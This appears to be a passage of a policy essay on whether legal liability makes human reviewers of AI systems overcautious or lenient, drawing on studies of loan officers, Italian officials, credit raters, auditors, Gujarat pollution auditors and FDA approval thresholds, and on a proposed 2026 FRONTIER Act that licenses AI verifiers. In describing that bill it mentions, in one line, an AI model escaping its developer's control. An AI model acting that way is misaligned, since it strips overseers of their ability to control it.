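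The pattern of bad loans fitted this explanation. Bad loans rose in the year of the discovery, when investigators were going through the books, and appeared to fall the next year before rising again. This is weaker evidence than the decline in lending, because the fall was too small to be statistically reliable and the researchers could not follow individual loans.

An AI reviewer who cleared a system last year and now finds a serious fault in it could face a similar temptation. Blocking the next version may expose the earlier mistake, while clearing it postpones the problem. Fear of blame would then make the same reviewer stricter about new systems and more lenient about those already approved. A larger penalty would not necessarily help, because it would also give the reviewer more reason to hide the earlier mistake.

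### An attempt to reassure the bankers

In 1999 the commission issued special guidance on how it would investigate bank staff. If vague rules were making officers overcautious, clearer rules should have reduced the effect of an investigation on lending. Banerjee and colleagues compared investigations before and after the change using yearly data, which show a smaller fall in lending than the quarterly data. The cumulative fall was 8.15% for investigations before the guidance and 7.64% for those after it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

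The new rules were still vague, so this evidence does not show that clear rules fail. The guidance did not require an inquiry into every loss, but it did require one once "a vigilance angle is evident". An officer considering a loan would still have had to guess what investigators might later call a vigilance angle. In April 2004 the government went further and removed lower-level loan officers from the commission's jurisdiction.

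Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the reduced lending was inefficient. They suspect it was, since other research had found that Indian firms could not get enough credit. But some deterrence was necessary to keep dishonest officers from lending public money to their friends.

### Italian officials and the fear of signing

Italians call officials' reluctance to approve things *paura della firma*, or "fear of signing". The Court of Auditors can make officials repay money that their decisions cost the state. In a 2017 Forum PA survey of almost 1,500 public employees, most called defensive administration a real problem that had grown over the previous five years (Battini and Decarolis, 2019).

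As with doctors, such complaints do not establish how much behaviour has changed. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis therefore looked at what officials and public bodies did. They studied the insurance policies on sale to officials who might have to pay for their mistakes, and compared the Court's activity with the timing of tenders for public works. Buying insurance is a useful sign that officials fear liability, because it costs money. But it is an ambiguous sign of defensive behaviour, because an official with good cover should have less reason to be defensive.

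In a separate survey, reported in *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, Battini and Decarolis asked officials in charge of public contracts about their own decisions and gave them hypothetical cases. The 538 respondents said that between 30% and 50% of their own and their organisation's decisions were defensive. In the hypothetical cases, only 10–20% chose the defensive option. Between 30% and 50% of respondents had insurance against liability.

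The difference resembles the one between doctors' reports and doctors' spending. An official may call a decision defensive because self-protection played some part in it, but in the hypothetical cases self-protection counted only if it changed the answer. The hypothetical cases could also understate how defensive officials are, since nobody can sue them for their answers.

Insurance does not remove all of officials' fear. *Burocrazia difensiva* (2021) notes that policies are often incomplete and do not cover damage to an official's reputation. It also argues that officials are less defensive when they can be punished for doing nothing, because they then have to weigh the risks of acting against those of excessive caution. The same reasoning applies in the threshold model, where bearing equal shares of the two losses removes the bias. Many officials in the survey thought that better legal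 training and payments for quick decisions would help.

In January 2026 Italy capped what officials must pay for losses they cause unintentionally. The cap is 30% of the loss or two years' gross salary, whichever is lower, according to L'Indipendente's *Corte dei conti, la riforma è legge* (2025). An official who earns €50,000 and causes a loss of €1 million would pay at most €100,000, and the public would bear the other €900,000. The association of Court of Auditors judges objected that the reform turns compensation into a limited penalty.

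The new law also lets regions and local governments, if they pass rules allowing it, submit certain large contracts to the Court for approval in advance. Under *Legge 07 gennaio 2026 n. 1* (2026), the Court must give reasons for any refusal. This makes refusing slightly harder for the reviewer, which few systems of review do. But advance approval could also encourage officials to send the Court decisions they could make themselves.

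In *La riforma della Corte dei conti tra passato ed attualità*, Francesco Sucameli, a judge of the Court of Auditors, argues that talk about the fear of signing has hidden the dangers of the reform. Sparano (2026), in *Tetto alla responsabilità, controllo preventivo, funzione consultiva e ritardi Pnrr*, reports that in February a regional section of the Court referred the law's treatment of gross negligence to the Constitutional Court. If the cap survives, researchers could compare how quickly officials sign contracts, and how much money those contracts lose, before and after the cap. Speed alone would not settle the argument, because an official who no longer worries about losses might also sign bad contracts quickly.

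### Fear of colleagues and superiors

People can also make defensive decisions when they have no reason to expect a lawsuit. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive component". About 80% admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their ten were defensive.

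Most of these managers did not see legal consequences as an important cause. Of the usable examples they gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague who was damaging the team, and said parts of the service had been stalled for 16 months. Another hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it.

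Managers made fewer defensive decisions if their teams tried to learn from failures rather than look for someone to blame. They also made fewer if they felt able to raise concerns with their own superiors. Together with job satisfaction, age and the other factors in the analysis, these two accounted for only about 13% of the variation between managers. A survey at a single point in time also can't show which came first. A manager who has made several bad defensive decisions may well come to think that the team handles failure badly.

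The figure of 2.5 could be too low or too high. Artinger and colleagues think it is conservative, because people dislike admitting to defensive decisions and some superiors may not have passed on the survey invitation. But it could be too high because a decision counted if it had any defensive component, and the managers themselves judged what would have been best for the organisation. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies.

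Marx-Fleck and colleagues questioned 153 people twice to see what comes before defensive decisions. They concluded that people are more likely to make such decisions when they fear losing their jobs, and less likely to when their team makes them feel safe taking risks. In their account, workers who already feel insecure try to protect what they have left, often by passing a risky decision to a colleague or manager.

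These findings suggest that legal protection alone may not stop in-house AI reviewers from being overcautious. A safe harbour would stop a court from punishing a reviewer for a reasonable clearance, but an executive could still blame the reviewer for it. Pressure inside an organisation can also favour approval. The German manager who hired the internal candidate gave in to superiors, and a reviewer whose superiors want to launch a product could similarly protect themselves by clearing it.

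Artinger and colleagues add that before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying them. If prices fell, many others would lose money too. Similarly, a reviewer with doubts about a type of system might clear it because every other reviewer has, and nobody is likely to single out one of them for blame.

### The British fire service

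British judges have sometimes refused to let people sue a public body, reasoning that the threat of liability would make its staff defensive. *Public Bodies Omissive Conduct Mysterious Veil Liability* (2017) criticises the highest courts for accepting this argument on the basis of "anecdote and assumption". It also objects that an ambulance trust may be liable for a failed rescue while the police and fire services owe no similar duty.

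In 1997 the Court of Appeal held a fire brigade liable after firefighters turned off the sprinklers in a burning building in Hampshire. According to the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, this caused about £16 million of damage that the sprinklers and the brigade together would have prevented. In two other cases decided at the same time, the court found that brigades had no duty to make sure there was enough water or to check whether a fire had spread to the building next door.

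The Lawyer's *Courts send mixed message to fire brigades on liability* called it a "bizarre twist" that firefighters who refused to attend a fire would still have legal protection. The ruling meant that a brigade could be liable for making a fire worse but not for failing to attend. If liability had the effect that judges feared, firefighters should have become more reluctant to intervene. In *‘Caparo Under Fire’*, Hartshorne, Smith and Everton (2000) used this ruling to compare such judicial predictions with the actual effects on the fire service.

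Firefighters probably would not respond as the simple model predicts. When they decide whether to turn off a sprinkler, they are at the scene with little time to think about a court case, and their employer would pay the damages. They also see what happens to people they fail to help. In the threshold model, even a modest concern for the public removed most of the distortion, and firefighters probably care more than that.

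AI reviewers have more time to worry about their legal position and are further from anyone they might harm or help. But the liability rules can be similar, since an evaluator who declines a risky job usually faces no claim over it.

### Penalties that improve judgment

A penalty for bad approvals can also make people look harder at the evidence. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with experienced loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The officers assessed loan applications under one of three payment schemes. The first paid them for approving loans, the second paid only for approved loans that performed well, and the third paid more for good loans but penalised defaults.

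According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised experiments, loan officers at these banks usually judge an application from a file that someone else has put together, without meeting the applicant. Officers in the experiment did the same, in up to fifteen one-hour sessions.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) found that loan officers put more effort into screening applications and made more profitable decisions under the scheme with the strongest rewards and penalties. Officers on a permissive scheme also rated loans as significantly less risky than officers paid for performance rated the same loans. A reviewer who is paid to approve AI systems may therefore come to believe they are safe.

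The incentives had a weaker effect when the payment came later or when officers could not lose much of their own money. Cole and colleagues point out that both conditions are standard in loan officers' contracts. Both conditions are also typical of AI reviewing, where harm may appear years after an approval and exceed what the reviewer could pay. Officers' responses to the incentives did not depend on how risk-averse or overconfident they were.

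The penalty in the experiment worked differently from the one in India's public banks, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Officers in the experiment knew exactly what a default would cost them and earned money for good loans. Officers in the public banks earned nothing for good loans, and one default could lead to years of investigation. A penalty for bad approvals seems more likely to improve judgment when there is also a reward for good ones.

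### How closely these settings resemble safety review

The estimates are hard to rank because they measure different things. The first four rows of the table compare behaviour under different levels of threat, while the last two rely on survey answers.

| Setting | Result | Closest equivalent in AI review |
|---|---|---|
| American heart patients, after states reduced liability | 5–9% less spending | Ordering fewer extra tests |
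| American military patients who cannot sue | 5% less inpatient spending | Ordering fewer extra tests |
| Indian bank branches after a fraud | About 8% less lending in yearly data, nearly 20% in quarterly data | Refusing approval |
| Nearby branches of the same bank | 0.8 points less growth, briefly | Refusing approval after a colleague gets into trouble |
| Italian contract officials, hypothetical cases | 10–20% choose defensively | Signing or delaying a release |
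| German managers, own reports | 25% of important decisions partly defensive | Giving in to pressure inside the company |

In the earlier set of 100 systems, the reviewer cleared 80 at a threshold of 20% and 50 at a threshold of 5%, a fall of about 38%. None of the measured changes in behaviour is that large. In the threshold model, modest liability could also cut a selfish reviewer's threshold from 10% to about 1%, but real doctors do not respond so strongly. Insurance, professional ethics and payment for treating patients probably all reduce the effect.

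Doctors, like AI reviewers, make expert judgments about uncertain dangers. But most of the defensive medicine that researchers have measured consists of doing more for a patient, who usually still gets treatment. Blocking an AI system is closer to refusing to operate, which hospital spending does not capture well. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to whether liability leads reviewers to order more tests than to whether it leads them to refuse approval.

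Loan officers are closer to AI safety reviewers in this respect. They can approve or refuse, they work largely from documents, and when they refuse a good applicant, most of the loss falls on someone else. Officers in India's public banks also faced a personal threat, as would a reviewer who could lose a licence. But they risked being accused of corruption, which is more frightening than being accused of careless testing. They also had no client who could take away their next contract, whereas an AI evaluator who depends on developers for work would have that reason to approve.

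Inquiries in India were rare, but bank lending still fell after one took place nearby. AI safety reviewers may likewise not feel safe, even though very few have faced claims so far. One well-publicised prosecution could affect many people who were at little risk themselves, although in India the effect on nearby branches was small and soon faded.

Loan officers also learn from their mistakes more easily than most safety reviewers can. Loans default often enough for an officer to learn which warning signs matter, and a bank can compare many decisions by the same person. Someone reviewing the most advanced AI models may clear only a few each year and never see the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent, so they would have to rely more on guesses about how a court or an employer might later judge their decisions.

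## Whether the added caution is excessive: credit raters, auditors and drug regulators

People who become more careful after a penalty rises may have been too careless before. To show that liability has made them overcautious, researchers need to know what happened to false clearances as well as false alarms, and they rarely have good records of both.

### What excess would look like

Added caution is easiest to judge excessive when a rule produces more false alarms and no fewer false clearances. Suppose a new law leads reviewers to block twenty more systems, all of them safe. That caution is excessive however much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm, because the public loses twenty useful systems and gains no safety.

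Real data are seldom this clear, because disasters are rare. If one system in a thousand would cause a disaster, a sample of 500 systems has about a 60% chance of containing none. Researchers studying a sample with none could find false alarms but no false clearances, so any increase in strictness would look like a pure loss.

Another sign of excessive caution is that people stop reacting to a reviewer's verdicts. Investors should sell when a trusted reviewer flags a company, but not when the reviewer flags nearly everyone, as the banks do in Takáts's model. Researchers can measure such reactions within days. But people may also ignore a verdict because they have lost faith in the reviewer for reasons unrelated to caution.

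Researchers can also calculate the right threshold from the harm each type of error does and compare it with the one in use. This is the most direct test, but it requires quantifying both harms.

### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies class bonds rated BBB− or higher as "investment grade" and the rest as "speculative grade". Before the 2008 crisis, agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed in huge numbers. The agencies faced little legal risk because they could usually argue that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech.

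In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis, made credit rating agencies easier to sue. Plaintiffs now only had to show that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to penalise them.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, point out that an agency may face a lawsuit if it gives an investment-grade rating to a company that then defaults, but is unlikely to face one if it gives a speculative rating to a company that stays solvent. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from before the Act with 8,019 from the 22 months after it, all for bonds of non-financial American companies.

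After adjusting for differences such as the state of the economy and companies' profits and debt, Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. For a bond that previously had an even chance of either grade, this would raise the chance of a speculative one from 50% to about 54%. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. In the unadjusted figures, the average rating improved from BB+ to BBB−, and the share of ratings that were false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%. But the economy was recovering and companies had higher profits and less debt, and false warnings fell less than these better finances would have predicted.

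After the Act, investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%. The fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, though this difference was only weakly significant. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that investors had learned to discount downgrades that agencies issued partly to protect themselves.

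However, their measure counts as a false warning every speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year, and few bonds default that quickly, even risky ones. If an agency correctly rated 100 companies BB, nearly 100 of those ratings might count as false warnings. The rise in false warnings is therefore largely the fall in ratings measured again with different adjustments, and the gap between 1.19 and 1.84 suggests that the adjustments matter a great deal. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and counted only ratings of B+ or lower, but most companies with those ratings do not default within two years either.

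They also could not tell whether stricter ratings prevented any false clearances, because none of the investment-grade bonds in their sample defaulted within a year, before or after the Act.

The study's best evidence that agencies were protecting themselves comes from comparing industries. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, have more future business to lose in industries where their smaller rival Fitch has a low market share. In the quarter of industries where Fitch's share was lowest, the odds of a speculative rating were 2.27 times as high after the Act as before it. In the other industries, ratings did not change significantly. Agencies also became stricter after the 2001 recession, but that change was not concentrated in industries where Fitch's share was low, so the pattern after 2010 is probably more than the usual caution after a recession.

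This comparison also suggests that lawsuits influenced ratings mainly through their effect on future business. The Act made agencies easier to sue in every industry, but ratings fell only in the industries where the agencies' reputations were most valuable.

Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts if a bond issuer included their ratings in the documents it filed for a new issue. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers include the ratings. The market for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. The agencies' refusal was a false alarm for every sound security in that market. It may also have been partly a bargaining tactic, since the agencies got what they wanted.

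### Did the ratings get worse?

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, disputes the claim that ratings deteriorated. He compared ratings from before, during and after the crisis, and checked how well they ranked companies by risk, how often they were wrong in either direction, how stable they were and how early they anticipated defaults. He found almost no sign of decline on any of these measures, and clear improvement in the ranking.

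Suppose 10 of 100 companies default. If the 20 companies with the lowest ratings include 8 of the 10, the agency has ranked them well, but if they include only 2, it has done no better than chance. The ranking test can detect better judgment but not excessive caution, because moving all 100 companies down a grade would leave the ranking unchanged. deHaan's counts of errors in each direction are more relevant to overcaution. They showed improvement or no change, which conflicts with the increase in false warnings that Dimitrov and colleagues reported.

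deHaan agrees that people relied less on ratings after the crisis. Interest rates on loans followed borrowers' ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to the rating. He thinks the likeliest reason is that the agencies' failures with mortgage securities had damaged their reputation. Lenders' use of Fitch's ratings fell less, and Fitch had played a smaller part in those failures. Lenders also began to rely on ratings again a few years later. If he is right, investors may have shrugged at downgrades that were as accurate as ever.

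deHaan concedes that it is hard to establish exactly why lenders lost interest. His "after" period also begins in July 2009, a year before the Act, so he measured the whole aftermath of the crisis and not the effect of liability alone.

The Act may also have made downgrades less informative when it ended an exemption that had let companies share private information with rating agencies without publishing it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes research showing that agencies then became more likely to issue downgrades after a company announced its earnings. A downgrade that follows public bad news gives investors less new information, even if the agency does not fear being sued. The agencies say the change was unlikely to have much effect on their access to private information.

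Later research is more favorable to the Act. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) finds that agencies waited for more quarters of good accounts before upgrading a company after the Act, mainly in industries where lawsuits are common. Downgrades hardly changed. Deserving companies had to wait longer for an upgrade, but the upgrades agencies gave were less likely to end in a reversal or a default.

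*An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that credit rating agencies relied more on companies' financial figures after the Act and became better at predicting defaults. Agencies that fear lawsuits have a reason to prefer figures they can show a judge. That preference seems to have improved ratings here, though it could have made them worse if agencies had ignored useful impressions that were hard to document.

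The results also vary with what the agencies were rating. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that Standard & Poor's gave American state governments higher and more stable ratings after the Act, with fewer downgrades. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues studied ratings of banks and other financial institutions in Europe after new post-crisis regulations there. They found less ratings inflation but more false warnings and unwarranted downgrades, and concluded that agencies had become more conservative without becoming more accurate.

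Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that legal and regulatory pressure made rating agencies stricter about companies, but much weaker evidence that it made their ratings of American companies less accurate.

Stricter ratings can do harm even if they are accurate. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. If the abandoned investments were sound, the added caution did harm that would not appear in any count of rating errors.

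### Auditors whose savings were at risk

An auditor who has reservations about a company's accounts can state them in a "modified" opinion, which is a public warning to investors. If auditors with more to lose issue more of these warnings, liability is making them stricter.

Until 2001, most British audit firms were partnerships in which each partner could lose their own savings because of a colleague's negligence. Partners could then protect themselves by forming a limited liability partnership. Suppose a firm has $50 million and loses a lawsuit for $150 million. In an ordinary partnership, the partners could have to pay the other $100 million themselves, whereas in a limited liability partnership only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

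*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) compared 38 British firms that switched to limited liability with 57 that did not, using almost 393,000 audits from 1999 to 2008. After switching, firms were no less likely to issue modified opinions, and their clients' accounts showed no more signs of manipulation. Fees did not change significantly either. Partners had less reason to check one another's work but more reason to be careful with their own, because that care could now protect their savings. These two effects may have cancelled out.

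The firms did change which clients they worked for. The share of their fees from companies listed on the stock market, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points compared with the other firms, and the average debt of their clients also rose. This fits the worry that liability leads reviewers to avoid the riskiest cases, although the effect was modest. Listed companies have to hire an auditor, so those the firms had been avoiding presumably found another.

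The British reform is a weak test of personal liability because negligent partners were as exposed as before. The contrast was sharper in China, where some audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability and others were companies that protected even negligent auditors' personal wealth. *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* (Firth, Mo and Wong, 2012) examined 5,007 audits of listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2004. It found that auditors with unlimited liability were more likely to issue modified opinions, and that firms issued fewer of them after becoming limited companies.

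Lennox and Li suggest that the protection for negligent auditors may explain why the Chinese results differ from theirs. They also note that Britain has other institutions that keep auditors honest, so personal liability may matter less there.

Whether the Chinese partnerships were too strict depends on how many of their warnings were deserved. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) covers the same years and finds that fraud was more likely among clients of the limited companies. The partnerships' strictness may therefore have prevented some fraud. But companies choose their auditors, and those planning to falsify their accounts had reason to avoid a strict firm.

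A later Chinese reform avoids some of this problem because it was mandatory for all audit firms. From 2010 they had to become limited liability partnerships, which again put negligent auditors' personal wealth at risk. According to *Legal liability, Government intervention, and auditor behavior*, auditors then issued more modified opinions and allowed less manipulation of earnings, but charged higher fees. Auditors who were only protecting themselves would not have needed to make clients correct their accounts. The higher fees may pay for extra work, extra risk or both.

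### Bankers and their wives' property

In nineteenth-century New England, how much a banker could lose depended partly on when he married. A husband traditionally gained control of his wife's property, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Suppose two bankers each have $10,000 and each marries a woman with another $10,000. If their banks fail, the one who married before the law could lose $20,000, but the other could lose only $10,000.

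In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran used these laws to study banks between 1867 and 1880. If the men running a bank had married after such a law was passed, the bank borrowed more heavily, made more risky and fraudulent loans and took longer to admit losses. It also lost more of its capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most.

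The bankers with more liability were clearly more careful, but they could have been too careful if they turned away good borrowers. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this in the records of about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Steam power was new to many of these firms and required a large upfront investment, so the owners would often have needed a loan. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the bankers in charge of that capital had married before or after a law that affected their liability.

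This is one of the few studies of liability that look for harm from excessive caution. The test is rough because the county's banks may not have lent to the firms studied, and they may have refused other worthwhile projects. It is still evidence against the idea that personal liability always prevents useful risk-taking.

Bankers also differ from reviewers because they shared in the profits from risky loans, which gave them a strong reason to lend. In the threshold model, such a gain makes people too lenient unless they also have a lot to lose. The New England results are therefore a better guide to reviewers who profit from approval than to salaried officials.

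### Polluting factories in Gujarat

An experiment that involved no new legal liability provides the clearest evidence on whether reviewers are too lenient. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

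They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited some of these factories and repeated a sample of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

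The researchers also had some measurements repeated in the control group to see how false the ordinary reports were. Auditors there typically reported pollution just below the legal limit. They said that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Many auditors worked for factories both inside and outside the arrangement, and they reported more truthfully on the ones inside it, so they already knew how to measure pollution accurately and had been choosing not to report it truthfully.

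The factories also had a reason to pollute less, because they could no longer count on a false report. Duflo and colleagues found that average emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Any of the four changes could have contributed. Random assignment stopped factories from rewarding lenient auditors with next year's contract, and central payment removed their control over the fee. In the threshold model, these two changes reduce the business that a reviewer loses by blocking a system. The fixed fee also had to cover the cost of a proper audit, whereas factories that only wanted a certificate could previously shop for a cheap one. The repeated measurements made a false report more likely to be detected. The bonus rewarded accuracy directly, but it began in the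 second year, so it cannot easily explain any improvement in the first.

The factories in the new scheme received all the changes at once, so comparing them with the control group cannot separate these effects. The changes may have depended on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no inspections could have invented the numbers without visiting the factory. Inspections alone would have left auditors under conflicting pressure from the regulator and the client who paid them.

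The repeated measurements also guarded against overcaution, a safeguard most liability rules lack. An auditor who reported a clean factory as dirty would have lost the bonus, just like one who reported a dirty factory as clean, because both reports would have been equally far from the second reading.

AI reviews are harder to check this way. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but it cannot measure whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe. The Gujarat auditors were also lying about something they could easily measure, while an honest AI evaluator may not know the answer. The experiment is therefore a good guide to what happens when companies choose and pay their own reviewers, but a poor guide to how reviewers behave when the evidence is unclear.

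### Is the American drug regulator too strict?

The best-developed attempt to calculate the right threshold concerns drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug can go on sale in the United States, mostly on evidence from clinical trials. By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether this figure minimises the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones.

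In a simplified version of the method, each trial produces a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones score m. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a cutoff c.

Let u be the share of candidate drugs that are useless and e the share that work. Let U be the harm from approving a useless drug and E the harm from rejecting an effective one. At the best cutoff, raising it slightly would prevent exactly as much harm from useless drugs as it would cause by keeping out effective ones. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, this gives:

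c = m/2 + ln(uU/eE)/m

The first term is halfway between the two average scores. The second raises the cutoff if useless drugs are common or very harmful, and lowers it if rejecting a good drug is the worse mistake. If half of all candidates work and m is 2.8, the results are as follows:

| Harm from rejecting an effective drug, compared with approving a useless one | Best cutoff | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
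|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as great | 0.83 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Equal | 1.40 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One fifth as great | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20% |
| One tenth as great | 2.22 | 1.3% | 28% |

The conventional 2.5% is close to the third row. A regulator who used it for every disease would act as if approving a useless drug were always about five times as bad as rejecting a good one.

The conventional cutoff would be far too strict for a fatal disease with no treatment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and rejecting a good drug does five times as much harm as approving a useless one. At the conventional cutoff, the regulator approves about 12 useless drugs and rejects 100 good ones. At the cutoff that minimizes total harm, it approves about 102 useless drugs and rejects 12 good ones. If each useless drug approved does 1 unit of harm, this change reduces the total from about 512 units to 162.

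Isakov and colleagues used a large American study of how much death and disability different diseases cause to estimate the harm of withholding a drug that works and the harm of approving a useless one. Withholding an effective drug is worse the more harm the disease does, whereas a useless drug harms patients mainly through its side effects.

For 25 of the deadliest diseases, Isakov and colleagues calculated what chance of approving a useless drug the regulator should accept. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, which patients often survive for many years, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the conventional limit is too lenient.

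These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one in five candidate drugs worked, the share of useless drugs it is best to approve in the first row of the table would fall from 20% to about 9%. Patients may also disagree about how bad side effects are compared with a small chance of survival. The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for some drugs against fatal diseases, so the strict result for pancreatic cancer describes the standard rule better than it describes every FDA decision.

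*A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, cites an earlier version of the analysis to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. It connects this caution to blame, since the people who die for lack of a good drug are in an "invisible graveyard" and the agency draws less blame for deaths that go unseen.

Blame may well explain some of the FDA's caution, but the calculation cannot show this because it measures only how far the threshold is from the best one, not the reason for the gap. The FDA presumably fears bad publicity over prostate drugs too, yet its standard for them is too lenient. Applying one threshold to very different diseases would make it too strict for some and too lenient for others, even if nobody ever blamed the regulator.

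The convention remains strong. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on draft guidance that the FDA issued in January, notes that the first approach the draft proposes is "Calibration to Type I Error Rate". This means designing Bayesian trials, like conventional ones, to limit the chance of approving a useless drug. A regulator can do that without deciding how bad it would be to reject a drug that works.

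An AI reviewer could use the same method if someone could estimate how often systems are dangerous, how well the tests detect the danger and how much harm each kind of error does. For a hiring tool, past cases could supply rough figures for all three. For the most advanced models, estimates of the harm vary too widely to settle on a figure. The right threshold for the probability of danger is about 0.1% if a false clearance is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, but about 0.0001% if it is a million times as bad.

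## What AI reviewers can be held liable for in 2026

The doctors, loan officers and auditors in these studies had something definite to lose, but most AI reviewers do not yet face a comparable penalty for clearing a dangerous system. Congress has not passed a law on the subject, and California's new audit laws punish violations of procedure more than wrong conclusions. The most severe penalty for a false clearance is in a bill that would also protect the reviewer from nearly every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

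For now, a developer can sue an auditor under ordinary law for breach of contract, and injured people can try to sue for negligence. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine after she slipped in shoes that carried its seal of approval. The court found that a business that endorses a product may owe a duty of care to people who rely on the endorsement, but it did not find that the publisher had been careless. Someone hurt by an AI system could try the same argument, but it would be harder for a person who never chose the system or knew that anyone had approved it.

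### Immunity and licences in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. An AI model must have contributed to the incident in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

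Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions were good enough, and report at least every six months.

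Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's "willful misconduct" caused death or serious injury. In that case, the victims or their representatives could sue. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

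Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of all this, and could not demand the IVO's documents until a court had ruled on any early motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger.

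As worded, the immunity does not cover an incident that injures ten people, because that is not a catastrophe under the bill. It also does not cover a developer's claim that a critical report drove away customers. The compliance auditors get no immunity, although they have the easier job of comparing a company's conduct with its own written promises.

An IVO could still lose its licence. The bill orders the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to write rules that require revocation in certain cases, including when models that an IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of risk mitigation, even if nobody has been hurt. The IVO can then keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

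This is close to strict liability, because an IVO that ran every sensible test would have no defence if it missed a danger nobody could have found. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for licensed verifiers, welcomed the power to revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field".

If verifiers are immune from liability, a licence has to be worth more to bring them back to the right threshold. In the earlier example, a verifier that bore 5% of the harm needed a licence worth about 32 units. With immunity, it bears none of the harm and needs one worth about 41 units. An IVO with three clients, each worth 2 units a year, would reach that figure if it expected to keep them all for about seven years.

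### Reasons to flag everything

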